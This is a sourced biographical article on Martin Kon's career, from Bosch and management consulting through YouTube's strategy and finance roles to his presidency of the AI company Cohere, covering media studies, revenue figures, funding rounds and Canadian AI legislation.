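# Martin Kon's career, from management consulting and YouTube to Cohere

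## Education and consulting career, 1989 to 2019

Martin Kon was president and chief operating officer of the AI company Cohere from February 2023 to August 2025, and has since been an adviser to the company and a member of its board. Cohere started in Toronto in 2019, and its founders came from Google Brain, an AI research division of Google's parent Alphabet, according to Fortune (2022). It builds large language models for businesses. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise, search and answer questions.

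The terms natural-language processing (NLP) and enterprise AI also recur in descriptions of Cohere. NLP is the branch of AI concerned with human language, and Kon and Cohere used the term for their field in 2022 and early 2023. McGill University's *Martin Kon*, a biography from that period, describes Cohere as a provider of NLP models. Enterprise AI, the term used in MWC Barcelona's *Martin Kon*, a later speaker biography, means AI sold to companies and governments for their own work, rather than chatbots sold to consumers.

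Kon spent 23 years as a management consultant, mostly to media and telecoms companies, before taking his first job at a technology company in 2019.

### Education and Bosch

Kon went to Upper Canada College, a private school in Toronto, and then to McGill University in Montreal, where he earned a Bachelor of Commerce in 1993. He then earned an MBA at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. *Martin Kon*, a job list on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, dates his time at McGill to 1989–93 and his MBA to 1995–96.

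Kon first worked for Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts. The Org lists a management internship there in 1991, while Kon was still an undergraduate, and an executive development programme from 1993 to 1995, which covers the time between the two degrees. Spangler, reporting Kon's later move to YouTube for the trade paper Variety, places the Bosch work in Germany and Spain. McGill University's biography also places the start of Kon's career in those two countries but doesn't name the company.

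### Oliver Wyman, 1996 to 2015

After Queen's, Kon joined Mercer Management Consulting, later renamed Oliver Wyman. According to The Org, he became an associate in 1996, a senior associate in 1999, a principal in 2000 and a partner in 2003. In such firms, associates do most of the research and analysis, and a principal runs the project from day to day. A partner finds clients, agrees with them on the question to study and is responsible to them for the result.

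By the time he left, Kon was co-head of the firm's global communications, media and technology practice. He also headed its New York office, but neither appointment has a firm date. The Org lists "partner" and "co-head" as a single entry from 2003 to 2015, so it is unclear when he became co-head. Kon worked in offices in New York, London, Toronto and Munich, according to Consulting.us' *YouTube hires consultant as vice president of strategy* (2019).

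Sources differ slightly on how long Kon stayed at the firm. Spangler gives "over 18 years", TheWrap gives 18, citing Kon's LinkedIn profile, Consulting.us gives "nearly two decades", and Tubefilter (2022) gives 20. The Org's dates of 1996 to 2015 are the best supported. They fit the first three figures, and the 20 looks rounded, since a full 20 years would mean Kon joined in 1995, when The Org shows him just starting his MBA. Spangler also dates his next job, at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), to 2015. Kon told Maclean's he had worked in consulting, which he called risk-averse, for 23 years, and that matches the span from 1996 to 2019.

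The years Kon spent at Bosch, the years of his MBA and the year of each promotion at Oliver Wyman come only from The Org, whose list appears to follow Kon's own online profile. Nothing contradicts these dates, but no employer or university has confirmed them. McGill does confirm his 1993 degree.

Mediabistro's *Oliver Wyman*, a job advertisement, describes the practice's work. The consultants advised communications clients, which were phone and cable operators, internet providers and the private equity groups that invest in them, on where to find growth, how to improve and sell their services, and how to organise themselves. They advised media clients, including broadcasters, publishers and online companies, on corporate, product and marketing strategy. Spangler lists similar companies that Kon advised over his whole consulting career: streaming platforms, film and television studios, broadcast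 and cable networks, music labels, and telecoms companies.

### Media.NYC.2020

Most consulting work stays confidential, but Media.NYC.2020 did not, because the client was a city government. New York's Economic Development Corporation, under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, worked with Oliver Wyman to assess how the city's media industry would change over the following decade. Growth forecasts reported by GlobeSt (2009) gave the city reason for concern. Traditional media companies expected to grow by less than 1% a year through 2015, while start-ups could grow by 35% a year, and much of the research and development in new media was happening outside New York.

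According to Oliver Wyman's *Media.NYC.2020*, the project had an advisory group of more than 80 media chief executives. Its chairs were Tim Armstrong of AOL, Jeffrey Bewkes of Time Warner, Peter Price of Premiere Previews and Martin Sorrell of the advertising group WPP. The project also canvassed more than 200 other media executives. The study covered what the industry's leaders expected, and many of them ran the companies whose future was in doubt.

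New York started from a strong position. HuffPost's *NYC's Digital Future*, a summary of the final report, counts 29 global media companies with headquarters in the city and 12 in Paris, which ranked second. New York had 20.4% of American magazine publishing jobs and 15.4% of book publishing jobs. But Seoul and Singapore were concentrating on new media, and São Paulo, Mexico City and Beijing each hoped to dominate their own region.

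The study identified five changes under way:

- consumers would make content as well as watch and read it, increasingly on mobile devices;
- markets outside the United States would matter more;
- blockbusters and narrow niche material would both grow, squeezing whatever lay between them;
- people would expect content chosen for them and available on demand;
- digital distribution would move value from expensive ownership to cheaper access.

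The group built three scenarios from these. Under "fragmentation", content loses value, advertising spending falls and the city's publishers and television producers suffer. Under "new equilibrium", the industry keeps growing at its present pace while advertising stays flat. Under "concentration", advertising grows and media companies gather in New York, bringing jobs across all sectors. The first would be bad for the city and the other two good, so the useful course for the city was to make itself attractive to new companies whichever way advertising went.

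Bloomberg's administration had already set out eight initiatives in July 2009. One was a fellowship for about 20 "rising star" entrepreneurs, and another was a tax-exempt bond programme to help companies pay for facilities and computer equipment. The city put $100,000 towards a 5,000-square-foot workspace for media freelancers in Lower Manhattan. JumpStart New Media would retrain displaced junior and mid-level employees for digital jobs, and NYC BigApps was an annual competition to build software using city data. The city also planned to help start-ups bid for its IT contracts and to recruit foreign media firms.

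The eighth, NYC Media Lab, was meant to connect media companies with university researchers and was modeled on laboratories at MIT and Stanford. The city's press release, *Mayor Bloomberg Launches NYC Media Lab* (2010), announced its opening that June with $250,000 from the Economic Development Corporation and two academic partners, Columbia University and the Polytechnic Institute of New York University. NYU's *Bloomberg announces NYC Media Lab* traces the lab and the other seven initiatives to Media.NYC.2020. The initiatives came out of that collaboration while it was still going on, though, and the city had carried out many of them by the time Oliver Wyman published the final report. The effect of any of them on the fortunes of New York's media companies is hard to isolate.

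Sources differ on Kon's role in Media.NYC.2020. Spangler writes that he "led" it, and Consulting.us, drawing on BCG's website, that he "headed" it. The authors' page of a 2017 study that Kon co-wrote for the same mayoral office's successors says only that he "supported" the initiative. That description is the safest, because the Economic Development Corporation was in charge, four media executives chaired the advisers, and Oliver Wyman's own account of the project does not name Kon. He may well have led the consultants' side, which would explain the stronger wording. The project's length is also uncertain. Spangler calls it a four-year effort, while HuffPost describes a two-year study; the four years may include the work with the city that continued around it.

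### Boston Consulting Group, 2015 to 2019

At BCG, Kon was a partner and managing director in the New York office, in the technology, media and telecommunications practice. The clients were of the same type as before, but BCG published some of the work under Kon's name, so the record of this period includes more than job titles.

The first example, *The Future of Television* (Arthofer, Hardarson and colleagues, 2016), examined "over-the-top" services, which deliver video through an ordinary internet connection instead of broadcast, cable or satellite. Kon was one of its five authors. These services earned about $25 billion in 2016, only about 5% of the global industry's revenue, but they were growing by more than 20% a year while traditional television grew by 2%. Five of the more than 500 services (Netflix, Amazon, Hulu, HBO and YouTube) earned about half the over-the-top revenue.

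The report mainly examined whether this would ruin local television production outside the United States, and concluded that it mostly would not. Spending on programmes was rising, especially in English-speaking countries, and amateurs were adding a great deal of local material. Jobs, however, grew more slowly than spending, or shrank. One explanation in the report was that mid-budget programmes were disappearing, as producers moved either to expensive hits, where much of the money goes to stars and locations, or to cheap niche shows. Media.NYC.2020 had forecast the same squeeze on the middle.

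Parts of the report's argument have little evidence behind them. The evidence on young viewers' habits came from a survey of 76 people aged 19 to 30, with results split across four countries. That sample is far too small to support the reported fall from 58% to 54% in the share of local stories in the professional content they watched. The report also drew partly on work for an unnamed North American telecommunications and media company. This is normal for a consultancy, whose published research also serves as advertising for its partners, but it is a reason to treat the report as informed industry opinion.

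The second study, BCG's *Music in New York City* (2017), covered the city's music industry. In June 2016, Mayor Bill de Blasio had added music to the duties of the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment, making it the first city agency responsible for music. The office's commissioner, Julie Menin, wanted to know how big the industry was. She and de Blasio released the study on 8 March 2017, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Study* (2017). Kon was one of seven authors, who ranged from an associate to a senior partner.

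The consultants interviewed more than 40 people in the business, but the numbers came mainly from official statistics. Federal payroll data cover 98% of American jobs but leave out the self-employed, a serious omission for musicians, so the team added Census Bureau figures for them. Official categories also do not match the music business, since "radio stations" includes talk radio and "independent artists" includes painters and writers. BCG therefore took a broad set of categories and reduced each one, a step it called a "haircut", to the share that its analysts and outside experts judged to be music.

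Companies seldom report revenue by city, so BCG estimated economic output, meaning business revenue plus the receipts of the self-employed, by assuming that New York's share of a sector's national output equals its share of that sector's national wages. For example, if workers in the city earn 25% of all wages in instrument-making, and the sector's national output is $100 million, BCG credits New York with $25 million. BCG then used multipliers from a standard economic model of how industries buy from one another to estimate two knock-on effects: "indirect" activity at suppliers such as law firms and caterers, and "induced" activity where employees spend their wages.

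| Effect, 2015 | Jobs | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (the music business itself) | 31,400 | $2.8 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Indirect (suppliers) | 10,100 | $0.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Induced (employees' spending) | 16,100 | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | 57,500 | $4.7 billion | $21.0 billion |

Tourists who came for concerts spent an estimated additional $400 million to $500 million. BCG left this estimate out of the total, calling it "more of an art than a science".

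Only a little over half of the nearly 60,000 jobs in the headline figure are in music. The figure counts jobs rather than people, so a guitarist who also teaches may be counted twice. BCG acknowledged that some of the induced activity would survive without a music industry, because workers would find other jobs in the city and keep spending. The $21 billion includes what music businesses pay each other, so it is larger than the income that music adds to the city's economy.

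BCG reported that music jobs were growing by 4% a year, against 3% for all jobs in the city. Its detailed tables show that direct output barely moved between 2000 and 2015, from $13.2 billion to $13.7 billion. Output from record labels, publishers and managers fell from $9.5 billion to $4.7 billion, while output from concerts, broadcasting, streaming and retail rose from $2.1 billion to $6.8 billion. *Why Digital Won't Silence New York City's Music Industry*, a shorter article by Banerjee, Mank and colleagues, again including Kon, reported that more than 20% of the city's smaller venues had closed in about a decade. The advice to the city was to teach musicians business skills, make festival permits easier to get, and offer mentoring and funding to digital music start-ups.

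According to The Org, Kon became a senior partner in 2019. The only evidence for this is again a profile, although BCG's publications from 2016 and 2017 do still list him as a partner. He started work as head of strategy at YouTube on 24 June 2019, and McGill University's *BCom alumnus appointed VP at YouTube* also gives this date. YouTube was one of the five companies that he and his co-authors had singled out three years earlier.

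## Strategy and finance chief at YouTube, 2019 to 2023

Kon joined YouTube as vice president of strategy on 24 June 2019. He took on business operations and data analytics in about 2020, and in 2021 became business finance officer, a job the press usually called chief financial officer (CFO). He left on 1 February 2023.

The 2020 step is the least certain. Tubefilter's *YouTube CFO Martin Kon exits to join AI startup Cohere* (2022) dates only Kon's arrival and the start of his finance job. Kahn's *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*, published in Fortune the same month, lists Kon's final duties but not when each began. His first job may have widened without a separate appointment. Tubefilter reported his departure date six weeks in advance, and the date fits an interview in the March issue of Maclean's (2023), conducted during Kon's first week back in Toronto.

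### Vice president of strategy

Kon worked from YouTube's headquarters in San Bruno, California, and reported to Robert Kyncl, the chief business officer and a former Netflix executive. The Royal Television Society's short profile *Robert Kyncl* lists his responsibilities as content and product partnerships around the world, operations, and the YouTube Partner Program, which supports creators, artists and media companies. Kon therefore joined the business side of the company rather than product design.

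YouTube described the job only in general terms, saying Kon would work with the company's leaders on its strategy and long-term plans. When Tubefilter asked for details, a representative replied that the role was "broad sweeping strategy and covers all of YouTube", according to *YouTube Brings In Veteran Management Consultant Martin Kon As New VP*. TheWrap got a similar answer, and the representative declined to say whether Kon would develop strategy for content moderation or help choose original shows.

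Both subjects were sensitive that month. Tubefilter reported that users had complained for months about videos and comments that sexualised young children, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was reportedly involved in YouTube's daily management. Earlier in June, YouTube had decided that the commentator Steven Crowder's abuse of the journalist Carlos Maza, which Tubefilter called racist and homophobic, did not break its rules. After an outcry, it stopped Crowder's channel from earning money and widened its policy on hateful content. YouTube also planned to make all its original programmes free to watch with advertising by 2020, instead of keeping them for paying subscribers. Tubefilter speculated that Kon might work on any of these problems.

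Consulting.us reported that Kon would also lead the long-term direction of original programming and distribution. This is weak evidence, because YouTube had declined to confirm the part about original shows and the article gets Kyncl's first name wrong.

Content moderation appears to have been the responsibility of Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, who became its chief executive in 2023. *Neal Mohan* (Bloom, 2020) lists "trust and safety", the industry's term for this work, among his responsibilities. The venture capital firm Greylock, introducing Mohan at an event in about 2022, said that he was responsible for creating and enforcing the policies on what YouTube allowed. These descriptions are later than Kon's appointment, so they don't rule out that Kon did some advisory work on moderation in 2019, but no account of his duties mentions it. Once Kon was finance chief, he probably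 dealt with moderation mainly as an expense, since Alphabet (2022) counts content review among the costs of operating its services.

Sources also disagree on whether the post was new. Tubefilter called it "newly-created", but Spangler names a predecessor, Sri Krishnamachari, who had moved to YouTube's business operations and strategy team in 2018. Spangler's account is better supported because it includes these details, while Tubefilter gives no source for its description. Both could be partly right, since the post seems to have been vacant for about half a year or more, and YouTube may have changed its rank or scope before hiring from outside. Even so, Kon was probably not the first person to do the job.

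### Business finance officer

By the time he left, Kon ran strategy, finance, business operations and commercial data analytics for YouTube worldwide. His teams worked in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, London and Singapore. Kon, who had previously reported to Kyncl, now reported to two more senior executives: Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, and Ruth Porat, Alphabet's CFO.

Kon's official title was business finance officer. "CFO" was a convenient shorthand, since he was YouTube's senior finance executive, and his later speaker biography for 4YFN, a technology event, lists him as "CFO (Business Finance Officer)". The job differed from that of a CFO at an independent company because YouTube is a business inside Alphabet, with no shares of its own.

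The CFO of a listed company signs off its published accounts, raises money from investors and lenders, and answers shareholders' questions about the results. At Alphabet, Porat had those duties. When Alphabet began publishing YouTube's advertising revenue in February 2020, Porat explained the change in the results announcement. On Alphabet's *2023 Q2 Earnings Call* (2023), held a few months after Kon left, Pichai and Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, described YouTube's progress, Porat presented the accounts, and no YouTube executive spoke.

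Kahn writes in Fortune that Kon's role at YouTube was more expansive than that of a traditional CFO. Kon also ran strategy and business operations, which many companies give to other executives, and oversaw the analysts who studied YouTube's commercial data. He was therefore responsible for the plans, the budgets and much of the information used to judge whether the plans were working.

The finance head of a division commonly reports to two people. The division's chief executive needs help deciding where to spend, and the parent company's CFO needs figures that do not depend on the division's optimism. The arrangement gave Kon regular contact with the finances of Alphabet, one of the world's largest companies, but Porat kept final control of its money.

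Much of this description comes from Kon. Tubefilter took the duties and locations from his LinkedIn profile, Kahn interviewed him, and Kon told Maclean's that he had reported to Porat and Wojcicki. The accounts agree, and Kahn's is the most useful because it gives the official title and explains the difference.

### YouTube's revenue

When Kon joined YouTube, Alphabet did not yet report its revenue separately. Alphabet first did so on 3 February 2020, and Axios' *Alphabet lifts the hood on YouTube financials* (2020) reported advertising revenue of $15.1 billion for 2019. The later figures below come from Alphabet's filing for 2021 and its *Annual Report* for 2022.

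| Year | YouTube advertising revenue | Change from previous year | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $15.1 billion | +36% | 9% |
| 2020 | $19.8 billion | +31% | 11% |
| 2021 | $28.8 billion | +46% | 11% |
| 2022 | $29.2 billion | +1% | 10% |

Advertising revenue almost doubled over these years, but nearly all of the increase came before 2022. Alphabet attributed the jump in 2021 to direct response advertisements, which ask viewers to buy or sign up at once, and brand advertisements, which promote a name. The increase also looked larger because advertisers had cut their spending early in the pandemic, in 2020. In 2022, Kon's last full year, revenue rose by only $398 million. Alphabet said that exchange rates had held growth back, and it warned that its overall revenue would grow more slowly after the unusual gains of the pandemic. Because the market swung so much, these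 figures show the size of the business Kon helped to run but can't be used to judge his performance.

The figures also leave out subscription revenue. In those years, Alphabet reported subscriptions such as YouTube Premium and YouTube TV under "Google other", along with app sales and devices such as Pixel phones, and did not say how much of that category came from YouTube. Kahn's figure of $28 billion for YouTube's annual revenues in 2021 therefore covers only advertising, and the total was higher.

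It is also impossible to say how profitable YouTube was under Kon, because Alphabet reports YouTube's profit only as part of Google Services, a division that includes Search, Android and Maps. The division had an operating profit of $91.9 billion in 2021 and $86.6 billion in 2022. YouTube has large costs of its own because it shares revenue with the people and companies who supply its videos. In early 2021, it said it had paid creators, artists and media companies more than $30 billion over three years. The advertising figures in the table do not subtract such payments.

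Kon's speaker biography gives a much larger number, $40 billion in YouTube revenue "in 2023", though Kon worked there for only one month of that year. The figure probably covers the 12 months ending in March 2023, ten of which fell before Kon left. On the July 2023 earnings call, Pichai said that revenues across YouTube's products had been nearly $40 billion for that period.

Pichai's figure covers subscriptions as well as advertising, which explains most of the gap between it and the table. Advertising brought in about $29 billion in 2022, so roughly $11 billion of the $40 billion must have come from elsewhere, mainly subscriptions. The biography's count of more than 85 million subscribers to YouTube's music, Premium and television services also points to this period, since Pichai said that YouTube had announced over 80 million for Music and Premium alone in late 2022.

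No exact total is available for the calendar year 2023, because Alphabet (2024) again reported YouTube's advertising separately but combined its subscriptions with other products. According to Game Industry Library (2024), which summarises company filings, advertising revenue rose by $2.3 billion, to about $31.5 billion. In Alphabet's *2023 Q4 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai put all subscriptions at $15 billion, but this includes the online storage service Google One. YouTube's total for 2023 was therefore between about $31.5 billion and $46.5 billion. The $40 billion figure is plausible for that year too, but it is better evidence of YouTube's size in Kon's final months if read as the total to March 2023.

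### YouTube Shorts

Maclean's says that when Kon was YouTube's CFO, "he and his team launched" Shorts, its short-video rival to TikTok. But Kon was not yet finance chief when Shorts first appeared. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube to launch TikTok rival Shorts, rolls out beta in India* reports that YouTube announced the service on 14 September 2020 and planned to release a test version in India within days. Google's *Two years of YouTube Shorts* (2022) also dates the Indian launch to that month. Users could film clips of up to 15 seconds on their phones, join several together and swipe from one video to the next.

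YouTube began offering the test version in the United States in early 2021. By then, the Shorts player was getting 6.5 billion views a day worldwide. In July 2021, Google (2021) announced the service in Indonesia and said it was available in more than 100 countries. Kon became finance chief sometime in 2021, so Maclean's description could fit part of this expansion, but not the original launch.

YouTube's product managers appear to have built Shorts, based on the people named in the sources. Chris Jaffe, a vice president of product management, wrote the launch announcement, which set out YouTube's plans for filming, finding and watching the videos. Neither that announcement nor the one for the United States mentions Kon. At a conference, Michael Nathanson of the research firm MoffettNathanson introduced Mohan as the executive who had been responsible for YouTube's move into Shorts while chief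 product officer (Alphabet, 2025).

Even so, Kon's teams may well have worked on the case for Shorts, its budget or its payments to creators. He was in charge of strategy in September 2020, and how to respond to TikTok was a strategic question. Shorts also needed a way to make money. In early 2021 YouTube was still working out how creators would earn from the videos, and it introduced advertisements on Shorts in 2022, when Kon was finance chief.

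The claim in Maclean's comes from the interviewer's introduction, though, and Kon doesn't mention Shorts in the interview itself. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Kahn that Kon had learned at YouTube how to bring new products to market, but Kahn's article doesn't connect this to Shorts or any other product. The safest description is that Kon was a senior executive on the business side while YouTube launched and expanded Shorts, and that product managers led the launch.

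## Joining Cohere and the first year, December 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, Cohere announced that Kon would become its president and chief operating officer (COO). He was still at YouTube at the time and did not start at Cohere until February 2023. Some accounts of Cohere's history mistakenly date his presidency from December.

There is good evidence that Cohere announced Kon's appointment before he started. Plushcap (2022), a site that indexes company blogs, lists the announcement among Cohere's posts for December 2022, and on 20 December Tubefilter described Kon's departure from Google as still to come. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*, says Kon joined in February 2023.

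Kon told Maclean's that he had thought about the decision for six to eight months. If so, he began considering it by about June 2022, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. That would mean the move did not begin as a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November, less than three weeks before Tubefilter's report.

### Cohere in early 2023 and Kon's job

Cohere was small, with 150 staff at the end of 2022 according to The Information's organisation chart. Hemmadi (2023), in *Cohere's Aidan Gomez on commercializing generative AI*, reported 175 in early February. Tubefilter reported that the company had raised $165 million, while Hemmadi gave $170 million, citing the data firm PitchBook.

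Gomez told Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, that Cohere's founders had no product in mind at first and built the infrastructure to train large language models on supercomputers. By the time Kon arrived, they were selling access to the models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive the result. Cohere also ran a non-profit research lab, Cohere For AI, whose community had more than 800 members in 90 countries.

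In the week of the announcement, Cohere released a model that could understand text in more than 100 languages. Gomez told Kahn that products for writing, summarising long texts and search were coming. He said the company's major project was "turning in a go-to-market direction", meaning towards selling what it had built.

Gomez said in a statement reported by Tubefilter that Kon would learn what business customers needed, bring products to market and help customers get value from them. Gomez did not mention research or fundraising in the statement, though Kon came to oversee fundraising as well.

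Gomez valued Kon's YouTube experience both for product launches and for building a community around a product. He told Kahn that developers were to Cohere what video creators are to YouTube. The comparison is loose, because creators earn money from YouTube, whereas developers pay Cohere and may wait months for their employers to approve the purchase. Kon's 23 years of advising large companies were arguably more relevant to the job, since Cohere wanted such companies as customers. Gomez seems to have valued this experience too, because his statement also mentioned Kon's "network".

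### Kon's case for the move

Kon explained the decision to Kahn with a four-step argument about the market. The evidence supports some steps much better than others.

He began by claiming that 90% of company data is unstructured, meaning it is not stored in the rows and columns of a database. Unstructured data includes photographs and video as well as emails, contracts and reports. Cohere's models handled only text, so the share they could use was smaller than 90%. Kahn's article gives no source for the number, but it is easy to believe that companies hold a great deal of text they rarely analyse.

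The next claim was that NLP is the key to unlocking this data. That was already partly true. Cohere's search tool, for example, could find a document by its meaning even when the user misspelled a word or chose a synonym. But as Kahn pointed out in the same newsletter, users had no easy way to tell whether a model's answer was accurate or made up. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had just banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many were wrong. Gomez thought the problem could be solved, and Cohere was researching retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first looks up relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. In December 2022, this was still a forecast of what the products would do.

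Kon's third step, that building a large language model takes very expensive computing, has the best support. Gomez told Hemmadi that training was extraordinarily expensive, although running a finished model cost far less because engineers could compress it. Fortune (2024) also called the cost of training "staggering". This cost recurs because models need updating, as a model trained before 2020 has no information about COVID-19. That is a reason to rent a model, but not necessarily to rent it from Cohere, since OpenAI was renting them out too. Companies could also download open-source models, which Gomez said in mid-2023 were making great progress, though he thought Cohere's were still ahead.

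Finally, Kon said that Google had the necessary infrastructure but used much of it to improve its existing products rather than to build tools for other businesses, while Cohere would bring "Google-quality A.I. to the masses". Kon had spent more than three years at Google and was in a position to know its priorities, but he was also about to join a company that would benefit if customers believed this. His comparison is best read as a sales argument informed by some inside knowledge.

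Google was also paying attention to outside businesses. Cohere trained its models in Google's data centres, on chips Google had designed for AI, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in October that Google was discussing an investment of at least $200 million in Cohere. Cohere declined to comment on any deal. By April 2024, Fortune was listing Google among the companies competing with Cohere to build the most capable models, so any gap in the market that Kon had identified did not last long.

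### The Maclean's interview

Kon's February interview with Maclean's ranged more widely. It was a friendly magazine conversation, and most of his answers went unchallenged.

Kon expected AI to take over routine tasks, such as drafting blog posts and product descriptions and summarising legal documents, video calls and customer enquiries. When the interviewer asked about journalism, Kon replied that there was nothing to worry about, because good journalism involves much more than a first draft. He said that spreadsheets and word processors had not put bankers or writers out of work, and that AI would likewise free people for "high-level stuff" such as structuring a story and refining an argument.

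An obvious objection to Kon's word processor example is that a language model writes the draft itself. Many people earn their living by writing drafts, including junior staff who learn higher-level work that way. Kon's other example, a banking app, also weakens his argument. He said that customers use the app happily and don't mind that no human is serving them, but the app is doing a teller's work. He drew the line at personal matters, such as talking to a therapist about a child, and said he didn't think technology would ever replace human interaction.

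Four months later, in BNN Bloomberg's *AI promises 'transformational' impact as Canadian startup secures funding* (2023), Kon described the same change in much larger terms. He compared AI's effect on intellectual labour with the steam engine's effect on physical labour, and called this "extremely exciting". Steam engines made whole trades obsolete and created others, which is a much bigger change than taking the dull parts out of existing jobs. The audiences may explain the difference, since Kon was reassuring a journalist in February and talking to a business channel about a funding round in June. In journalism, by late 2026 The Logic, the Canadian business news site where Hemmadi's reports appear, was advertising its work as "100% human-crafted journalism". This suggests that readers had stopped taking human authorship for granted, though it doesn't measure the effect on jobs.

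The interviewer also asked whether the combination of innovation and speed ever scared Kon. He said it did not, as long as "the right people with the right values" were in charge and worried enough to lie awake now and then. He meant Cohere's founders, who he said wanted to do the right thing without pressure from government or fear of bad publicity. As evidence, he cited best practices, including precautions against harm, that Cohere had drawn up with two competitors, OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

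Even if Kon was right about the founders, their values could not constrain other companies, and competition can push well-meaning people to release products early. Some of the people he would presumably have counted as the right ones were soon worried too. In the same interview, Kon called the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, an investor in Cohere, "the go-to AI luminary". Within months, Hinton had left Google and was warning about the risks of AI.

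VentureBeat asked Gomez and Kon about those warnings in the summer of 2023. Gomez said he took Hinton extremely seriously but gave risks to humanity as a whole a lower priority than nearer ones, such as false information and the use of models where the stakes were too high for them. Asked about a survey in which 42% of chief executives thought AI could lead to human extinction within ten years, Kon said he had never heard this from the executives he met, who worried about bias and the problems Gomez had named. In September 2026, the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action on the risks (Karadeglija, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*).

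### Bill C-27

Kon's comments on regulation concerned Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced on 16 June 2022. The bill combined a new privacy law for businesses with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have set rules for developing and using AI. The Maclean's interviewer suggested that such a law might frighten founders.

Kon replied that AI "certainly needs to have reasonable guardrails", but that lawmakers should consider its economic and social value to Canada. He said he had become an American and could simply cross the border. He warned that companies could do much the same by making their American subsidiary the parent, which he said "would be a real shame".

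He did not say that Cohere planned to do this, or which parts of the bill he objected to. It also falls short as a threat, because changing the legal parent would not move the researchers or the customers, and countries commonly apply their rules to whatever companies sell within their borders, wherever the head office is. Cohere had less at stake in Canadian rules than Kon's answer implied. In February 2024 he said that almost all its business came from abroad (Hemmadi, 2024, *Cohere's Martin Kon wants corporate Canada to pick up the phone*).

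Cohere didn't act as if regulation was about to drive it away. Gomez told VentureBeat that he was happy with how Cohere had scored in a study of AI models against the European Union's draft AI law, and that the company didn't wait for regulation before thinking about such issues. In September 2023 Cohere signed voluntary commitments on AI safety in the United States and Canada. Signing a voluntary code is much easier than obeying a law with penalties, so this doesn't prove that Cohere would have welcomed AIDA.

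Bill C-27 never passed, so nobody found out whether companies would leave. The Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-27* (2022), shows that the House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. A committee then spent 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024 without finishing. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Mondaq gives the date as 5 January, but Parliament's record and DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) give it as 6 January.

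In Mondaq's account of AIDA's failure, the act came as a surprise inside a bill that was mainly about privacy, and many people thought it a serious fault that the government had not properly consulted industry or civil society beforehand. Companies leaving play little part in this account. The criticism was closer to Kon's request that lawmakers seek advice from people in the field, which he also made to Maclean's, than to his warning about the border.

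The government has since addressed privacy and AI in separate bills. It introduced a privacy bill in June 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). It was still in committee on 5 December 2026, and MediaPolicy.ca expected work on amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill is mainly about protecting children online, so it would probably affect Cohere, which sells to businesses, much less than AIDA would have.

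### The $270 million round

On 8 June 2023, four months after Kon started, Cohere announced $270 million in new capital as part of its Series C, usually a start-up's third large round of venture funding. This was more than the company had raised in total before then. Cohere's press release (2023) named Inovia Capital as the lead investor, alongside the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Oracle, Salesforce Ventures and others from five countries. VentureBeat reported that the round valued Cohere at more than $2 billion.

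Kon told BNN Bloomberg that Cohere had insisted on not taking "a massive cheque from a single cloud provider". He said such a provider would mainly want to lock in revenue from computing. A cloud provider that invests in an AI company can expect to get much of the money back, because the company spends it renting the provider's computers. The company may then find it hard to switch providers. Kon didn't name OpenAI in this remark, but the contrast was plain, since Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI in January and OpenAI built on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

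Cohere was independent, but not completely, because its investors Oracle and Nvidia could both hope for business from it. Oracle rents out computing, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. Kon partly conceded this to VentureBeat when he said that Cohere's investors were "not just" investing to have the revenue come back to them. Independence also meant less funding, since Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI was about 37 times the size of Cohere's round.

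VentureBeat asked Kon whether it was a weakness for OpenAI if its business customers could use only Azure. He avoided criticising OpenAI and said that different companies care about different things. Since joining Cohere, he had spoken to more than 100 senior executives, and many wanted to keep their data private, control which country it was stored in, and adapt a model to it without the data leaving their own systems. Cohere responded to these concerns by being "cloud-agnostic", which meant customers could run its models with any large cloud provider or on their own premises. Gomez added that customers who can switch providers can bargain with them.

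Those conversations were the first part of the job as Gomez had defined it, and 100 in under five months is a fast pace. They are weaker evidence about the market, because executives who agree to meet Cohere's president are more likely than others to want what Cohere sells, and Kon didn't say how many went on to buy. The funding round mostly showed what investors expected, though Kon said it corroborated Cohere's position in the marketplace. The press release mentioned work with LivePerson, a customer-service software company, but gave no revenue figures.

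Cohere also began to sell through consulting firms, an industry Kon had worked in. It formed a partnership with McKinsey to build AI systems for McKinsey's clients, and McKinsey's announcement included a photograph of Kon and Gomez with one of the firm's senior partners. By late 2023 Cohere had about 275 employees, up from 150 a year earlier.

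## President of Cohere until August 2025, and adviser since

By the time Kon stepped down in August 2025, his job had grown beyond the one Gomez described in 2022. Hemmadi reported that Kon oversaw revenue and fundraising and joined meetings with key clients and investors. Like the three founders, he was also a public face of Cohere, appearing on business panels and at technology conferences and meeting policymakers.

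Kon also sat on Cohere's board. In April 2025, The Information listed its six members as Kon, the three founders, and one partner each from the venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Index Ventures.

According to MWC Barcelona's March 2026 biography, Kon "built and led" Cohere's strategic, commercial, financial and operational functions. Cohere had no chief financial officer until August 2025, which supports the claim about finance. The claim that he built these functions is harder to check, because Gomez was already turning the company towards sales when Kon arrived.

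### Two rounds of $500 million

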